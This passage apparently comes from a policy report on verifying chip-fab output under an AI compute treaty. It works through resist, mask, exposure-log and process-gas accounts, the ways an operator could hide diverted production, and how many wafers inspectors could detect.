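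More recently, a TSMC patent, *Method and Apparatus for Coating Photo Resist over a Substrate* (Feng, Lee and colleagues, 2023), put the usual amount of resist for a 300 mm wafer at 0.6 to 1.5 ml, depending on the type. A simple recipe with three spin speeds needed about 0.7 ml to produce an even film. Changing the speed more often and moving the nozzle sideways during the dispense reduced this to between 0.4 and 0.6 ml. The method covers both EUV and deep ultraviolet resists.

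They also found that one resist coated the wafer evenly at 0.4 ml but failed at 0.3 ml, and that a slightly thicker one worked at 0.5 ml but failed at 0.4 ml. These tests used bare silicon, so wafers with circuits on them may need more resist.

Fabs have a strong commercial reason to make such changes. Feng and colleagues estimate that theirs saves more than $10 million a year, and note that EUV resist costs much more than deep-ultraviolet resist. *Lithography cost savings through resist reduction and monitoring program* (Couteau, Lindauer and colleagues, 2011) reported cuts in resist use of up to 60% at the chipmaker Spansion. A fab can therefore halve its resist use while making the same chips, so an inspector could not choose a coefficient from published figures.

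Outsiders also have little data. *Sustainable Materials Discovery in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Mannan, Myers and colleagues, 2026) compares four materials and finds that trade secrets restrict data most for photoresist. The number of coatings per wafer and the rework rate in the following examples are therefore assumptions.

### Resist that never reaches a product

The example fab from the wafer account starts 600,000 wafers a year. If it coats each one 80 times with 0.8 ml of resist, or 64 ml per wafer, its product wafers take 38,400 litres a year. The fab also uses resist in ways that do not depend directly on the number of wafers.

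Staff flush each new filter with photoresist because it contains air, which can form bubbles and cause defects. In *Solvent pre-wetting as an effective start-up method for point-of-use filter*, Umeda, Sugiyama and colleagues needed 3,500 ml of resist (nearly four quart bottles) to clear the air from one filter, but only 1,900 ml when they wetted the filter with solvent first. In an earlier TSMC patent, *System and method for replacing resist filter* (2013), Kao and Huang put the flush at more than two litres and proposed using a cheaper solvent for it.

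If the example fab has 200 resist pumps and changes each filter four times a year (both assumed), the filter changes use 2,800 litres of resist a year with dry filters and 1,520 litres with wetted ones. An operator who declared dry filters but used wetted ones would have 1,280 litres to spare, enough for 20,000 wafers.

The flushed resist may also be reusable. The pump used in *Improving material-specific dispense processes for low-defect coatings* (Brakensiek, Braggin and colleagues, 2011) can return filtered liquid to its bottle. *Photoresist recycling apparatus* (Lin, Hung and Lin, 2020), a TSMC patent, describes a way to remove bubbles from resist that has flushed a new filter. An inspector who watched 3.5 litres pass through a filter would still need to see where the liquid went.

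The fab could lose resist in several other ways (all quantities assumed):

- **Idle nozzles.** Tracks dispense a little resist into the drain from time to time to keep the nozzle ready. If each of 200 nozzles releases 1 ml an hour, the fab loses 1,752 litres a year.
- **Recoating.** If a coating fails and staff notice immediately, they can strip the wafer and coat it again. Couteau and colleagues explain that if the fault goes unnoticed until a later measurement, they have to scrap the wafer. Recoating 2% of the time would take 768 litres.
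- **Bottle residue.** Hovinen and colleagues' system signals that the bag is nearly empty before any gas can enter the line, so some liquid may stay behind. A residue of 1% would be about 400 litres.
- **Expiry.** Resist typically keeps for at least six months. If 2% of it expired before use, the fab would discard about 800 litres.

Together with the dry filter changes, these losses total about 6,500 litres, or 17% of the amount used on product wafers. That would be enough to coat 100,000 more wafers, so each kind of loss needs its own line in the account.

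Environmental regulators already have a template for such a list. The OECD's *Emission Scenario Document on Photoresist Use in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2010) covers bottle residue, spun-off resist, equipment cleaning, developing and stripping. Its standard loss estimates are deliberately set high, so they are likely to overstate the real losses. That is safe for a regulator worried about pollution, but an inspector who copied the estimates could let the operator write off resist it still had.

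### What inspectors could measure

| Flow | Best available measurement | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bottles | Count and weigh them | Whether the contents match the label |
| Resist dispensed on wafers | Pump records | Calibration errors that many pumps share |
| Filter changes | Count them, and weigh the bottles before and after | Whether the flushed resist became waste |
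| Recoating | Track records | Whether the wafer needed it |
| Bottle residue | Weigh the empty bottles | Very little |
| Expired resist | Count sealed bottles and watch their destruction | Whether someone has replaced the contents |
| Spun-off resist | Analyse the mixed waste | Most of the quantity |

Weighing the bottles would show precisely how much resist has left stock. The IAEA expects a good balance to have a systematic error of 0.02%, which would be about 10 litres in 48,000. Each bottle could also carry a radio tag, as in Hovinen and colleagues' design, so that inspectors could match full bottles to empty ones.

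The pumps are nearly as consistent. According to the pump maker Entegris' data sheet, *IntelliGen ULV Dispense System*, repeated dispenses stay within 0.02 ml at three standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.007 ml. If the errors are independent, they add up to less than 0.05 litres over the fab's 48 million coatings.

A consistent pump can still dispense the wrong amount. Vijayaraghavan (2016), in *High Precision Dispense System*, reports a repeatability of ±1% but an accuracy of only ±2% for a system from the equipment maker SUSS MicroTec. If every pump in the example fab dispensed 2% more than its setting, perhaps because of a shared faulty reference, the excess would be 768 litres a year. If the 200 pumps instead had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2%, and handled equal amounts, the standard deviation of the total error would be only 54 litres a year.

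Pump records would also give inspectors a count of coatings. The Entegris pump has a clock and can confirm each dispense, and Couteau and colleagues tracked every dispense at Spansion. The chipmaker STMicroelectronics reports in Entegris' *Case Study* that it could store the pump data in its fab management systems. An inspector could use these records to distinguish a change in the number of coatings from a change in the amount dispensed per coating.

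### The ratio to declare

For each type of resist and each product, the operator would declare how much resist a coating takes and how many coatings a wafer needs. The expected use is then:

expected use = volume per coating × coatings per wafer × number of wafers

The inspector adds up the results for all products that use the same resist, then adds the separate lines for filters, recoating and other losses.

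Suppose the operator of the example fab declares 1.0 ml per coating. With 80 coatings on each of 600,000 wafers, the expected use is 48,000 litres. But the fab uses only 0.8 ml per coating, so it needs 38,400 litres. The other 9,600 litres would coat 150,000 more wafers, a quarter of the declared production. At 30 working chips per wafer, that is 4.5 million chips. The operator could buy all 48,000 litres openly and the resist account would still balance.

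An accurate declaration could also go out of date. If the fab really used 1.0 ml at first, then cut this to 0.5 ml by adopting a recipe like TSMC's, the spare resist would be enough to double production. Inspectors would need to approve each recipe change or check the declared volume independently.

Physics sets a lower limit on the volume of resist needed to coat a wafer. If no resist in the fab could coat a wafer with less than 0.4 ml, the 48,000 litres would be enough for at most 1.5 million wafers. This maximum does not depend on the operator's declared recipe, but it is two and a half times the declared production, so the fab would probably run out of machine time before reaching it.

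A new coating method could make the ratio obsolete. Semiconductor Engineering describes a "dry" resist from the equipment maker Lam Research, which a machine deposits on the wafer from chemical vapours instead of spinning on a liquid. Lam said this reduces waste by a factor of five to ten. If a fab switched one layer to this method, inspectors would have to remove that layer from the liquid resist account and track the new chemicals.

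### Why each resist needs its own account

Fabs use different resists for different wavelengths of light. The most detailed layers may need EUV. Others use immersion lithography, which shines deep-ultraviolet light through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Less detailed layers use older methods. The example fab's 80 coatings might divide as follows, at the declared 1.0 ml each:

| Type of resist | Coatings per wafer (assumed) | Declared use per year |
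|---|---|---|
| EUV | 15 | 9,000 litres |
| Immersion | 35 | 21,000 litres |
| Older methods | 30 | 18,000 litres |
| Total | 80 | 48,000 litres |

If a hidden fab needs only EUV resist, the declared fab could send it 900 litres and save the same volume by using 5% less of the older resist per coating. The total volume of resist would not change. At 15 ml per wafer, the diverted resist would be enough for the EUV layers of 60,000 wafers.

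Separate accounts would show a 10% excess in EUV resist and a 5% shortfall in the older type. They would also keep a large error in one account from hiding a small diversion in another. A 3% error in the total is 1,440 litres, equal to 16% of all the EUV resist, while a 3% error in the EUV account alone is 270 litres.

Extra wafers inside the declared fab would raise the use of all three types and of other coatings. The Semiconductor PFAS Consortium describes antireflective layers that fabs may apply under or over the resist, and top coats that protect it from the water in immersion lithography. An operator who exaggerated only the resist volume would still have to explain the missing antireflective coating.

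These accounts would also have large one-off losses. Brakensiek and colleagues say that installing a new antireflective coating on a track usually takes at least 8 to 10 litres before the first test wafer. A better procedure for filling the filter reduced the volume flushed by 50% to 70%. Because the loss depends on the procedure, an operator could exaggerate it too.

### Masks as items

Inspectors can return to an item account for masks. Each mask should be in the fab, at a declared workshop or on the list of destroyed masks. A missing mask is more serious than a missing bottle of resist, because a hidden fab could use the mask for years.

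But the number of masks hardly limits the number of wafers. Semiconductor Engineering gives a throughput of 170 wafers an hour for an EUV scanner, the machine that prints the pattern. At that rate, one mask in constant use could print nearly 1.5 million wafers a year. For a resist that needs more light, the article gives about 105 wafers an hour, or 920,000 a year. The example fab could therefore print its declared 600,000 wafers, and several hundred thousand more, with one mask per layer. It would probably keep spare masks, which would raise the limit further.

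The mask account would be much better at showing which chips the fab can make. If each of the 80 layers needs its own mask, a secret design could require 80 new masks. But a small change to a declared design, such as removing the lock on undeclared chips, might need only one. Inspectors would therefore have to check the pattern on each mask against the declared design, which would mean seeing some of the chipmaker's most valuable secrets.

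Mask accounts would also need to cover the workshops that make the masks. A workshop could produce two copies of a mask and declare one, and the fab's own account would still balance. Some masks carry no product design. Semiconductor Engineering mentions "dummy" masks, which staff send through an EUV scanner to check whether it is shedding particles. The accounts would need to include these too, so that an operator could not hide a working mask by calling it a dummy.

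### Mask life and cleaning

Masks wear out slowly because deposits build up on them during use and cleaning can gradually damage the pattern. Cleaning records therefore give a rough idea of how much a mask has been used.

Suppose the fab cleans each mask after about 20,000 wafers. The declared 600,000 wafers would then require 30 cleanings per layer, and another 150,000 wafers would raise the number to 37 or 38. But if the normal interval varies between 15,000 and 25,000 wafers, the declared production alone could require 24 to 40 cleanings, so the cleaning records would not reliably reveal even a 25% increase in production.

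Cleaning records would be useful for checking individual masks. If an operator retired a mask after only a few cleanings, inspectors could ask to examine the damage. Inspectors should also watch the operator destroy the mask, because a worn mask may still print some working chips. Otherwise, the operator could gradually assemble a second set from masks that the fab had officially discarded.

### What exposure counts add

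Scanner logs could provide the measure of volume that a list of masks lacks. A scanner prints one rectangle of the wafer, moves to the next and repeats the pattern. The largest rectangle on a standard scanner is 26 by 33 mm, or about 8.6 cm². The example fab's 8 cm² chips almost fill it, so each exposure prints one layer of one chip. With 60 chips per wafer, a year's production takes 36 million exposures per layer and 2.88 billion in total. (The fab might also expose incomplete chips at the edge of the wafer.)

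If the log records the mask, the wafer's number and the time of each exposure, inspectors can compare it with the other accounts. For one layer, the year's figures might be (all assumed):

- 594,000 product wafers reached the layer.
- The fab stripped and printed 6,000 of them a second time, so the scanners processed 600,000 wafers.
- Staff also removed 5,000 faulty coatings before exposure and coated 7,000 test wafers that they never exposed, so the tracks applied 612,000 coatings.

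If the operator runs 6,000 undeclared wafers, the scanners process 606,000 wafers and the tracks apply 618,000 coatings. The extra resist is 4.8 litres for this layer and 384 litres for all 80, half the error that a 2% pump fault would cause. But the extra passes also appear in a count, which has almost no measurement error.

The operator could try to explain the extra passes as repeats, and declare 12,000 repeats instead of 6,000. But the same 6,000 extra passes would appear at all 80 layers, whereas real repeats should be more common at the difficult layers and in the weeks when a machine was faulty.

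Exposure logs would also help detect wafers falsely declared as scrap or monitors in the wafer account. If the operator claimed that a wafer broke at layer 20, the log should contain no exposure of it at layer 21. To declare a finished wafer as scrap, the operator would have to claim that the fault appeared after the last exposure. If a declared monitor wafer had been made into an undeclared product, the log would contain its exposures through a full set of product masks.

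The different records would therefore point to different kinds of diversion, provided that the operator had not falsified them:

| Diversion | Resist accounts | Exposure counts | Mask account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra wafers of a declared design | All types rise | Rise on every mask in the set | No change |
| Extra wafers of a secret design | All types rise | Include masks that nobody declared | Undeclared masks present |
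| Resist sent to a hidden fab | One or more types rise | No change | No change |
| Masks sent to a hidden fab | No change | No change | Masks missing |

Resist sent to a hidden fab would be the hardest of these to detect, because the operator could hide thousands of litres by overstating the volume used per coating, and no other record would change.

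## Gas accounts

A fab uses up its process gases as it does its resist, so inspectors would need a consumption account for them too. Large American fabs already keep one for some of these gases, because a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule has required them since 2010 to report the greenhouse gases they use and emit. The electronics part of the rule, subpart I, is the closest working example of a fab gas account.

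The rule covers nitrous oxide and gases that contain fluorine, such as nitrogen trifluoride (NF3) and carbon tetrafluoride (CF4). EPA's *Technical Support Document for Process Emissions from Electronics Manufacture* (2010) describes their main uses. In etching, a plasma (an electrically charged gas) supplies fluorine atoms, which react with the exposed film and remove it. Machines that deposit films also coat their own chamber walls, so the fab periodically cleans the walls with fluorine in the same way. Nitrous oxide helps form some silicon oxide films.

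The programme may not last. In September 2025, EPA proposed permanently ending the reporting duty for 46 categories of facility, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). The programme covers 47, including electronics manufacturing, according to the trade news site Manufacturing Dive. EPA postponed the deadline for the 2025 reports to 30 October 2026, and subpart I was still in the federal regulations in July. Subpart I's method would remain useful to inspectors even if the duty to report ended.

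### Stocks, purchases and heels

The consumption equation appears in eCFR's *Calculating GHG emissions*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations:

gas used = opening stock − closing stock + acquisitions − disbursements

Disbursements are mostly heels, the gas left in containers that the fab returns to its supplier. The fab does not have to weigh each one. It calculates the total as:

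disbursements = sum of (heel factor × number of containers × full capacity) + gas in containers measured separately

Fab staff normally replace a gas container when its weight or pressure falls to a set trigger point. The heel factor is the mass of gas left at that point divided by the mass in a full container. The fab needs a separate factor for each gas and type of container.

Suppose the example fab buys 1,000 containers of NF3 a year, each holding 200 kg, and replaces them when 20 kg remains. (All the numbers for this fab's gas, here and below, are assumed.) The heel factor is 10%. If the fab starts and ends the year with 20,000 kg in stock, its use is:

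20,000 − 20,000 + 200,000 − 20,000 = 180,000 kg

Heels vary, so the rule sets tolerances. If staff replace a container at a point more than 20% away from the usual trigger, they must weigh the container or measure its pressure. The limit is 50% for containers that hold less than 9.08 kg of gas. The fab must also calculate a new heel factor if it changes the trigger by more than 5%.

These percentages apply to the heel, so the effect on the account is much smaller. In the example, staff could replace a container with anywhere from 16 to 24 kg left in it, without weighing it. But an operator who ran all 1,000 containers down to 16 kg and declared 20 kg for each would gain 4,000 kg of gas a year, or 2.2% of the fab's declared use, so inspectors would want to weigh every returned container.

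A standard heel factor taken from outside the fab would be worse. Industry comments on the rule, answered in EPA (2010), cite a 2009 survey in which 81% of participating fabs used purchase records and a default factor. The usual default was 10%, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). But one company reported that its returned heels were only 4.3% of the gas it used. It estimated that using its own factors made its consumption figures 5.9% more accurate, which is about the difference between its real heels and the default. A diverter with heels that small could declare the default and divert nearly 6% of its purchases.

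EPA also simplified the stocktaking. Companies objected to measuring the gas in every partly used container, since a fab may have hundreds connected at once. The rule counts connected containers as full at the start and end of the year. EPA reasoned that any error would balance out in later years.

This is reasonable for an annual emissions report but less so for frequent inspections. If 50 of the example fab's containers are in use on the day of each stocktaking, and each is equally likely to hold any amount between 20 and 200 kg, the shortcut introduces an error in the calculated use with a standard deviation of about 520 kg. That is 0.3% of a year's use but 3.5% of a month's. Inspectors who wanted a monthly account would have to measure how much gas is left in the containers in use.

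### Scales, gauges and flow meters

EPA originally required the instruments for measuring heels to be accurate to 1% of full scale. On a scale that can weigh 300 pounds, this allows an error of 3 pounds, no matter how little gas is in the container. In a 2010 industry survey, 74% of respondents had instruments that met this standard. The rest probably had errors of 2% to 4%. The current rule refers instead to general calibration requirements, which companies commenting in 2010 said were 5%.

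An error of even 1% of a scale's full range can be large compared with the heel, the gas left in a returned container. A container holding 200 kg of gas might weigh 450 kg including the steel, so the fab would need a scale that goes up to 500 kg. A 1% error would then be 5 kg, a quarter of a 20 kg heel. If the scale read 5 kg too high for every returned container, and the fab returned 1,000 containers a year, the account would understate gas use by 5,000 kg a year.

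Most of this error would cancel if staff weighed each container on the same scale when it arrived and when it left. The rule instead lets the fab take the initial weight from the supplier's documents. An inspectorate could require both weighings and use better scales.

Measuring pressure avoids the problem of weighing gas in heavy steel containers. The rule converts pressure to mass using the gas law pV = ZnRT, where p is the pressure, V the container's volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant, T the absolute temperature and Z a correction for the particular gas. Near room temperature, a thermometer error of 3°C changes the result by about 1%. The method does not work for a container that still holds liquid, because the pressure stays nearly constant until the liquid has evaporated. Inspectors would have to weigh those containers.

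Flow meters could measure how much gas reaches each machine, but according to the industry's comments, no fab in the 2010 survey tracked its gas consumption with flow meters accurate to 1%. As with resist pumps, an error shared by all the meters would matter most.

EPA had also discussed having suppliers weigh the returned containers. The Semiconductor Industry Association replied that a used container might not be individually identifiable after leaving service, and that suppliers often collected from several fabs in one trip. Inspectors could solve both problems by numbering the containers and weighing them at the fab's gate.

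### Predicting gas use from wafers

The stock equation gives the fab's total use but not the amount its production should have needed. For that, the most relevant part of subpart I is the apportioning model, which divides the total among different processes:

gas used by a process = apportioning factor × total gas used

EPA needs to know how much gas each process uses because some processes release much more of their gas than others. eCFR's *Electronics Manufacturing* requires the model that divides gas use among processes to use a measurable quantity, such as wafer starts or wafer passes, rather than an engineer's judgement of how much gas a process needs. A fab may also measure each process's gas use directly with flow meters and scales.

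Suppose each wafer in the example fab makes 40 passes through deposition machines, which use an average of 6 g of NF3 per pass for cleaning, and 60 passes through etching machines, which use 1 g per pass. Each wafer needs 240 g for cleaning and 60 g for etching, so the apportioning factors are 80% and 20%. For 50,000 wafers a month, the model predicts monthly use of 15,000 kg of NF3.

Wafer starts are easier to count than passes, but inspectors would have to check which wafers the count includes. Subpart I includes test wafers in wafer starts, whereas the wafer account here lists monitor wafers separately. The example fab starts 50,000 product wafers a month and uses monitor wafers 100,000 times. Counting every monitor use as a start would triple the total, although a monitor wafer may go through only one machine. Counting passes would avoid this distortion.

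The fab must then compare the model with its actual gas use:

1. It chooses a period of at least 30 days and at most a year. During this time, wafer starts must be at least 50% of installed capacity or 70% of the year's average rate.
2. It measures how much it used of the fluorinated gas that it consumes in the largest quantity by mass, among those it has to apportion.
3. It calculates how much of that gas the model predicts.
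4. The two figures may differ by no more than 20% of the actual use.

For the example fab, 20% of actual use is a wide margin. The model predicts 15,000 kg, but the fab could use up to 18,750 kg and still pass, because the difference of 3,750 kg is 20% of 18,750 kg. That difference is 25% of the predicted amount.

The rule applies the same test when several fabs share one gas supply and the model has to divide the gas between them. A shared pipe would be a serious gap for inspectors. An undeclared building could draw gas from it without moving any containers, so inspectors would need a meter on each branch.

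### Why 20% is not a standard deviation

The 20% figure is a legal ceiling, not a measure of how much gas use varies in a typical fab, so an inspector should not use it as sigma in the 3.29 sigma rule. That would put the smallest detectable diversion at 66% of the fab's gas, which may be far too pessimistic.

A fab whose model is always 8% too low would pass, and so would one whose model's error swings between −15% and +15%. An inspector could correct the first model but not the second, because only the first has a constant error.

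The test may also make models look more accurate than they are. The fab chooses the dates, so it could pick an unusually steady month. It may combine the largest gas with a second one, and errors in the two can then offset each other. One comparison a year also shows little about how much the error varies from month to month.

Fabs must report the result of the comparison to EPA, according to eCFR. These results would be the best available evidence of what fabs achieve, but EPA does not appear to have published them, so inspectors would probably have to collect their own data. With 24 monthly comparisons from one fab, they could estimate the standard deviation to within about 15%, if the errors were independent and roughly normal.

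### What changes the gas used per wafer

Much of the variation would come from chamber cleaning, because the gas it needs depends on the residue in the chamber. A thicker film leaves more residue, and a fab can choose to clean after every wafer or after several. In the example fab, a clean uses 24 g of NF3 and takes place after every four wafers. The following changes would alter monthly use even though the number of product wafers stayed at 50,000:

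| Change | Effect on monthly NF3 use |
|---|---|
| Cleaning after every five wafers | −2,400 kg |
| Making films 10% thicker in half the deposition passes | +600 kg |
| Using an etching recipe that needs 10% less gas | −300 kg |
| Running 50,000 more monitor wafers through deposition machines | +300 kg |
| Running one extra clean a day in each of 300 chambers | +216 kg |

The first figure assumes that each clean still takes 24 g. After five wafers there would be more residue to remove, so the real saving might be smaller. This decision could still change the fab's total gas use by up to 16%. An operator who made the change secretly could use the saved gas for undeclared wafers.

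The extra cleans might follow maintenance or an idle period. Some machines may also let gas flow while they wait for wafers. Like the monthly flushes with the cleaning chemical, this gas use would not fall when production falls.

Inspectors could remove much of this variation by counting cleans instead of wafers. The machines' logs should show when each clean began, how long it lasted and which recipe it followed. Inspectors would still need to check that the fab had a reason for each clean, because an operator could record cleans that never happened and keep the gas.

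Inspectors would need a new account if the fab changed gases. If the fab replaced NF3 with another cleaning gas in a tenth of its chambers, NF3 use would fall by 1,200 kg a month. Inspectors who tracked only NF3 might mistake this for a drop in production, or might not notice if the fab used the NF3 saved to process extra wafers.

### Gases that flow all the time

Subpart I leaves out nitrogen, argon and other bulk gases that do not warm the climate. Fabs use large amounts of nitrogen to keep air and moisture out of pipes and machines. Much of it flows whether or not a wafer is present, whereas etching and cleaning gases flow mostly while a machine is running a recipe.

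Bulk gases are poor evidence of extra production because much of their use does not vary with output. Suppose that 90% of a fab's nitrogen use is constant and the other 10% rises in proportion to the number of wafers. If the operator runs 1% more wafers, nitrogen use rises by only 0.1%. To detect this under the 3.29 sigma rule, inspectors would need a total error of about 0.03%, including any change in leaks or in the number of machines connected. Use of a gas tied to wafer passes would rise by about 1%.

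Bulk gas may also arrive by pipe from a plant that extracts it from the air, so there may be no containers to count. Inspectors could still use gas consumption as a rough check. A supposedly closed building that still drew nitrogen at its normal rate would deserve a visit.

### Published estimates per wafer or chip

Two models from 2025 appear to offer figures that an inspector could use, but neither measures a fab's gas purchases.

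*CarbonClarity* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) estimates the greenhouse gas emissions from making a square centimetre of chip. Its "gas per area" is the amount of gas released, which depends on how much gas the process breaks down and how much the fab destroys afterwards. The uncertainty in this amount comes from IPCC error ranges, which reach 300% for sulphur hexafluoride. For 7-nanometre chips, the paper calculates average emissions equivalent to 2.52 kg of carbon dioxide per square centimetre, with a standard deviation of 0.99 kg. That 39% spread also includes differences in electricity supply, energy use and yield. It reflects how little an outsider knows about an unidentified fab, and an inspector with access to one fab's records should be able to make a much more precise estimate.

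In *ForgetMeNot*, Basu Roy, Kanakagiri and colleagues (2025) model fluorinated emissions from each stage of production. They multiply an assumed amount of gas per unit of chip area by the number of steps, and adjust for newer manufacturing processes. They report estimates within 4.7% of real fab emissions, but the real figures come from EPA's Toxics Release Inventory, which they had also used to set the amounts of gas in the model. The match is therefore weak evidence that the model could predict emissions from a fab whose data they had not used.

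The paper's worked example also wrongly assumes that an advanced Intel processor comes from a 150 mm wafer instead of a 300 mm one. It assumes that the fab recovers 90% of its gas, so emissions should be 10% of the gas used. With the paper's inputs, that gives about 2,730 g of carbon dioxide equivalent for etching. The paper reports 24,560 g, which matches a calculation that multiplies by 90% instead. An inspector should not use the paper's figures as consumption coefficients.

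### Could exhaust measurements close the balance?

Inspectors could not account for all the gas that enters a fab by measuring what leaves its exhaust stacks, because most fluorinated gas changes into other substances on the way. The plasma breaks much of it down, and abatement systems, which burn or otherwise treat the exhaust, destroy most of the rest.

Subpart I gives default values for both stages. Applying them to 300 mm wafers, and assuming that abatement treats all the exhaust and never fails, gives these results:

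| Gas and use | Leaves the machine unchanged | Destroyed by abatement | Reaches the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF3, cleaning with a remote plasma | 1.8% | 96% | 0.07% |
| NF3, etching | 16% | 96% | 0.6% |
| Sulphur hexafluoride, etching | 30% | 95% | 1.5% |
| CF4, etching | 65% | 87% | 8.5% |
| Nitrous oxide, depositing films | 50% | 60% | 20% |

The example fab uses 12,000 kg of NF3 for cleaning each month. If it used remote plasmas, which form outside the chamber, about 8.6 kg of that would reach the stack. To estimate the fab's NF3 use from the stack measurement, an inspector would have to multiply it by nearly 1,400. If abatement actually destroyed 95% of the NF3 reaching it instead of the assumed 96%, both emissions and the inspector's estimate would be a quarter higher.

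Other gases can turn into CF4, which complicates tracking it even though more of it survives. Under the rule's defaults, each kilogram of NF3 used for remote cleaning forms 0.037 kg of CF4 if the fab also uses the same machines for films containing carbon. Each kilogram of NF3 also forms 0.5 kg of fluorine gas. Some fuel-burning abatement systems can turn that fluorine into more CF4, by default 0.116 kg of CF4 per kilogram of fluorine.

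If the example fab bought 1,000 kg of CF4 a month for etching, about 85 kg of it would reach the stack. The CF4 formed during cleaning would add 58 kg after abatement. Burners of this kind would add nearly 700 kg if all the cleaning exhaust went through them. In that case, only a tenth of the CF4 in the stack would be purchased gas.

Tracking fluorine atoms would avoid this confusion, because chemical reactions do not destroy them. A kilogram of NF3 contains 0.80 kg of fluorine. The default values for remote cleaning account for about 0.55 kg of it in the exhaust before abatement, nearly all as fluorine gas. The remaining 0.25 kg or so must be in compounds that the rule doesn't count, such as silicon tetrafluoride from the residue on the chamber walls. Abatement can then move fluorine from the exhaust into wastewater, where it mixes with fluorine from the acids that fabs use to clean and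 etch wafers. To close the balance, inspectors would have to measure all these flows and subtract the fluorine that came from the acids.

The rule allows fabs to test their stacks, but the results would not give inspectors an independent figure for consumption. During a test of at least eight hours, the fab measures its emissions and the gas its machines use, then divides the emissions by the gas use to get an emission factor. It then multiplies this factor by the year's gas use, which it has already calculated from its stocks and purchases.

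After three annual tests, a fab may test less often if its results are consistent. The relative standard deviation of its overall emission factor must be no more than 15%, and that for each major gas must be below 20%. These limits are standard deviations, but they apply to emissions and are maximum allowed values. If an inspector's estimate of gas use had an error of 15%, the detectable diversion would be 49% of the gas.

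Sensors on individual machines would probably be more useful than measurements at the stack. Each clean should produce a burst of fluorine compounds in the machine's exhaust, so a sensor there could count the cleans even if it measured the amount of gas inaccurately. Inspectors could then compare the count with the machine's log.

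## How large a diversion would show, and how soon

The accounts described so far have errors ranging from about 14 wafers a year, for a careful wafer count, to as much as 20% of actual use, for a gas model that barely passes EPA's test. Whether any of them is accurate enough depends on how many missing chips would matter.

### A significant quantity of chips

The IAEA can set a significant quantity for plutonium because a bomb needs a certain minimum amount. Computing has no equivalent minimum number of chips, because half as many can do the same calculation in about twice the time. The number that matters therefore depends on what a violator wants to compute and how long it can wait.

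The lowest candidate is the draft treaty's cluster limit of 16 H100s, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues set their thresholds low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Their training cap of 10^24 operations is below the amount used to train two existing models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24).

A much higher candidate is 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the size at which satellites and other methods can usually find a facility that nobody has hidden. (One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one H100.) At half their theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the treaty's cap in about 28 hours. They could also do a training run as large as the one for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) in about seven weeks. The seven-week estimate is based on *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale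 training runs* (Lee, 2025), which calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could do 23 such runs a month. Epoch AI put the site at about 370,000 H100-equivalents at the time, so each run would need about 16,000 of them for a month.

Inspectors could also use the size of a frontier training cluster as a benchmark. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's ranking, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Several companies share the site, so any single training run there probably uses fewer.

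Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had already brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

To convert these figures to wafers, an inspector needs the size of each chip and the yield. The H100 measures 814 mm², according to Readly (2024), close to the maximum of about 858 mm² for a single chip. Nvidia's newer B200 combines two chips of about 800 mm² in one package. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counts 110,000 processors of this generation as 278,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 each. All these chips are close in size to the example fab's 8 cm² chips, so the table uses that fab's assumed 60 chip sites per wafer and 50% yield. It ignores packaging losses.

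| Candidate | H100-equivalents | Wafers needed for H100s | Wafers needed for B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster limit in the draft treaty | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Facility that satellites can usually find | 10,000 | 334 | 264 |
| Chips smuggled to China through 2025 | 660,000 | 22,000 | 17,400 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 49,200 | 38,900 |

The yield makes much less difference than the choice of candidate. Epoch AI assumes that 40% to 70% of the B200's chips work, most likely 60%. At yields in that range, 10,000 H100s would take 239 to 417 wafers.

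No fab account would have caught the chips in the smuggling estimate, because their makers produced and sold them openly and they went missing later. The estimate shows how many chips a determined buyer can collect, but it is the total from many separate schemes over two years. The cases that Epoch AI lists range from a student with six chips to an alleged scheme involving about 80,000, half of them B200s, which contain two dies each. At 30 working dies per wafer, the largest case would correspond to 4,000 wafers.

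A threshold based on the largest cluster would also rise quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it more than triples each year. But as Scher and colleagues point out, better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computing. Each year, a violator would therefore need fewer chips to reach a given capability, while the rising threshold would allow it more chips.

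At the other extreme, the treaty's limit is less than one wafer, which inspectors could enforce only by following every wafer and chip individually. A significant quantity of 10,000 H100-equivalents seems a reasonable compromise for judging an account. A violator could do a great deal with that many, and inspectors could not count on finding a smaller facility by other means. Inspectors would need to review the figure as algorithms improved.

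Fab safeguards would also need a deadline for detecting a diversion, as the IAEA has for separated plutonium. A wafer takes 91 days to pass through the example fab, so inspectors who noticed a missing blank wafer immediately would have about three months before it became a finished one. If finished chips were taken instead, the violator would only have to package and install them. An annual balance could come most of a year too late in either case.

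### What an annual balance would catch

Suppose that the standard deviation of the example fab's account is a fixed share of its 600,000 wafer starts a year. The 3.29 sigma rule then gives the following detectable diversions:

| Account error (assumed) | Error in wafers | Detectable diversion | Chip sites on those wafers | Working chips at 50% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 300 | 987 wafers | 59,000 | 30,000 |
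| 1% | 6,000 | 19,740 wafers | 1.2 million | 590,000 |
| 10% | 60,000 | 197,400 wafers | 11.8 million | 5.9 million |

By comparison, 10,000 chip sites fit on just 167 wafers, and 10,000 working chips on 334.

An error of 0.05% might be realistic for a wafer account if inspectors could examine most of the scrap. That is about 20 times the error from counting alone, but less than a quarter of the error from taking the operator's word about scrap. An error of 1% would be very good for a consumption account, because the inspector would have to know the average use per wafer to better than 1%. The 10% row might describe a gas account that relies on wafer starts and ignores changes in how often the fab cleans its chambers.

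The same assumptions give the chance that each diversion would cause an alarm, if the operator took all the wafers from this one fab in one year:

| Diversion | 0.05% error | 1% error | 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 334 wafers (10,000 H100s) | 30% | 6% | 5% |
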